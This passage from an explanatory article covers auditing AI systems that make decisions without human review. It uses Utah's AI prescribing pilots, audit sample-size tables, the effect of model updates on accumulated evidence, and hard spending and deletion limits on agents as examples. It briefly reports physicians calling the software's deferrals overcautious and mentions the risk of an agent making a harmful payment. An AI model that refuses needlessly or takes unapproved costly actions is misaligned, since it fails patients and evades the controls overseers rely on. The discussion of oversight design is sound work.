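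The pilot's first term ran until October 2026, and any extension was up to the office, according to the state's FAQ. The published documents show that the pilot reached phase one, but not whether the office has extended it or allowed any drug group into phase two. The state has started an independent evaluation, but the documents contain no results from it.

In October, Utah approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and drugs without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026). The FAQ describes stricter rules for pilots in which AI diagnoses and treats a condition, such as acne. At first, two physicians must approve every prescription. The company can apply to advance only after hundreds of cases with at least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops", which are rules such as not treating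 pregnant patients. The system returns to full human review after a severe adverse event or critical failure, a kind of rule that Doctronic's original agreement lacked.

### How many decisions to audit

Doctronic's third phase sets the size of the audit as a percentage of renewals, but an audit's precision depends on the number of cases reviewed. With 1,000 renewals a month, a 5% audit covers 50 cases, which is too few to reveal much. With 100,000, it covers 5,000, which may be more than necessary.

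The insurer described earlier can choose how many claims to check by deciding what change in the fraud rate it wants to detect. Fraud among its automatically paid claims rose from 1% to 5%. One investigator can check ten claims a day.

| Claims audited a month | Frauds that trigger a return to review | Chance of a false alarm at 1% | Chance of detecting the rise to 5% | Investigator's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
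| 50 | 3 | 1% | 46% | 5 days |
| 100 | 4 | 2% | 74% | 10 days |
| 200 | 6 | 2% | 94% | 20 days |

The smallest audit would miss the problem in more than half of all months. It would probably catch the problem within a few months, so it could still be the right choice if each fraud costs little.

Random audits are nearly useless for very rare errors. If one decision in 10,000 is disastrous, an audit of 200 decisions a month will include a disastrous one about every four years. The organization has to rely on other signals, such as complaints, reports from pharmacists and records of injuries, and treat a single disaster as a reason to review every similar case.

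### When an update voids the evidence

All these figures apply to one version of a system. After physicians called some of the software's deferrals overcautious, Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. The 91% agreement rate would not cover those additional approvals. If the tuned software approved 100 of the requests it used to defer, chosen at random, about 69 would be requests that physicians thought it was right to defer.

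The agreement does not require the count to restart after an update. Mello has warned that vendors may substantially change a tool after adoption without the scrutiny it first received, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

An organization doesn't always have to restart the whole review process after updating a system. It can run the old and new versions on the same stored cases and have experts review only those where the decisions differ. If the versions differ on 200 of 10,000 cases, and experts reviewing those 200 find ten where the new version is wrong and the old one was right, the update has added errors in at most 0.1% of the 10,000 cases.

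Comparing a new version with the old one on stored cases works well for X-rays, because both versions can read the same film. It works less well for software that talks to patients, since the new version may ask questions that the stored answers don't cover. Doctronic could test an update on actors or simulated patients, then go back to having people approve every case for a while. These steps would be justified for a new underlying model but not for a spelling correction.

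### When models change faster than evidence accumulates

The most that an organization can prove about any version from its own cases depends on how long it keeps that version:

*lowest provable error rate ≈ 3 / (cases reviewed per month × months between updates)*

A firm's AI agent might complete 50 tasks every working day, or about 1,050 a month. If staff check every task and find no serious error, they can show within a month that the serious error rate is below about 0.3%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take nearly two and a half years. If the firm replaces the model every six months, it can show at best that each version's rate is below about 1 in 2,100. If staff also check only a tenth of the tasks, that limit is about 1 in 210.

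Slow feedback makes the problem worse. Suppliers may replace a general-purpose model several times before a trial as slow as the Swedish breast-screening trial reports its results. Even Qazi and colleagues' two ChatGPT trials used different models.

A newer model may well be better, so keeping an old one just to finish a trial can also lead to avoidable deaths or lost money. But a model that is better on average can still make new kinds of rare errors. Firms that use agents should ask suppliers for notice of updates and the option of staying on the old version while they test the new one. They also need a permanent set of test cases that includes every case earlier versions got seriously wrong.

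Agents are harder to test than software that reads one kind of film, because their tasks vary more. A thousand correctly filed invoices provide little evidence about how an agent will handle a contract dispute. An agent that finishes one large project a week completes only 26 in six months, and even if all 26 succeed, its true failure rate could still be 11%.

Limiting what an agent can do usually protects a firm from rare, serious errors better than relying on the agent's track record. If the agent needs a person's approval to pay more than $500 or delete a backup, the firm doesn't need 30,000 error-free cases to know that the agent won't empty the firm's bank account in a single payment. The limit also stays in place when the model changes, as long as the firm enforces it in separate software rather than through instructions to the agent.
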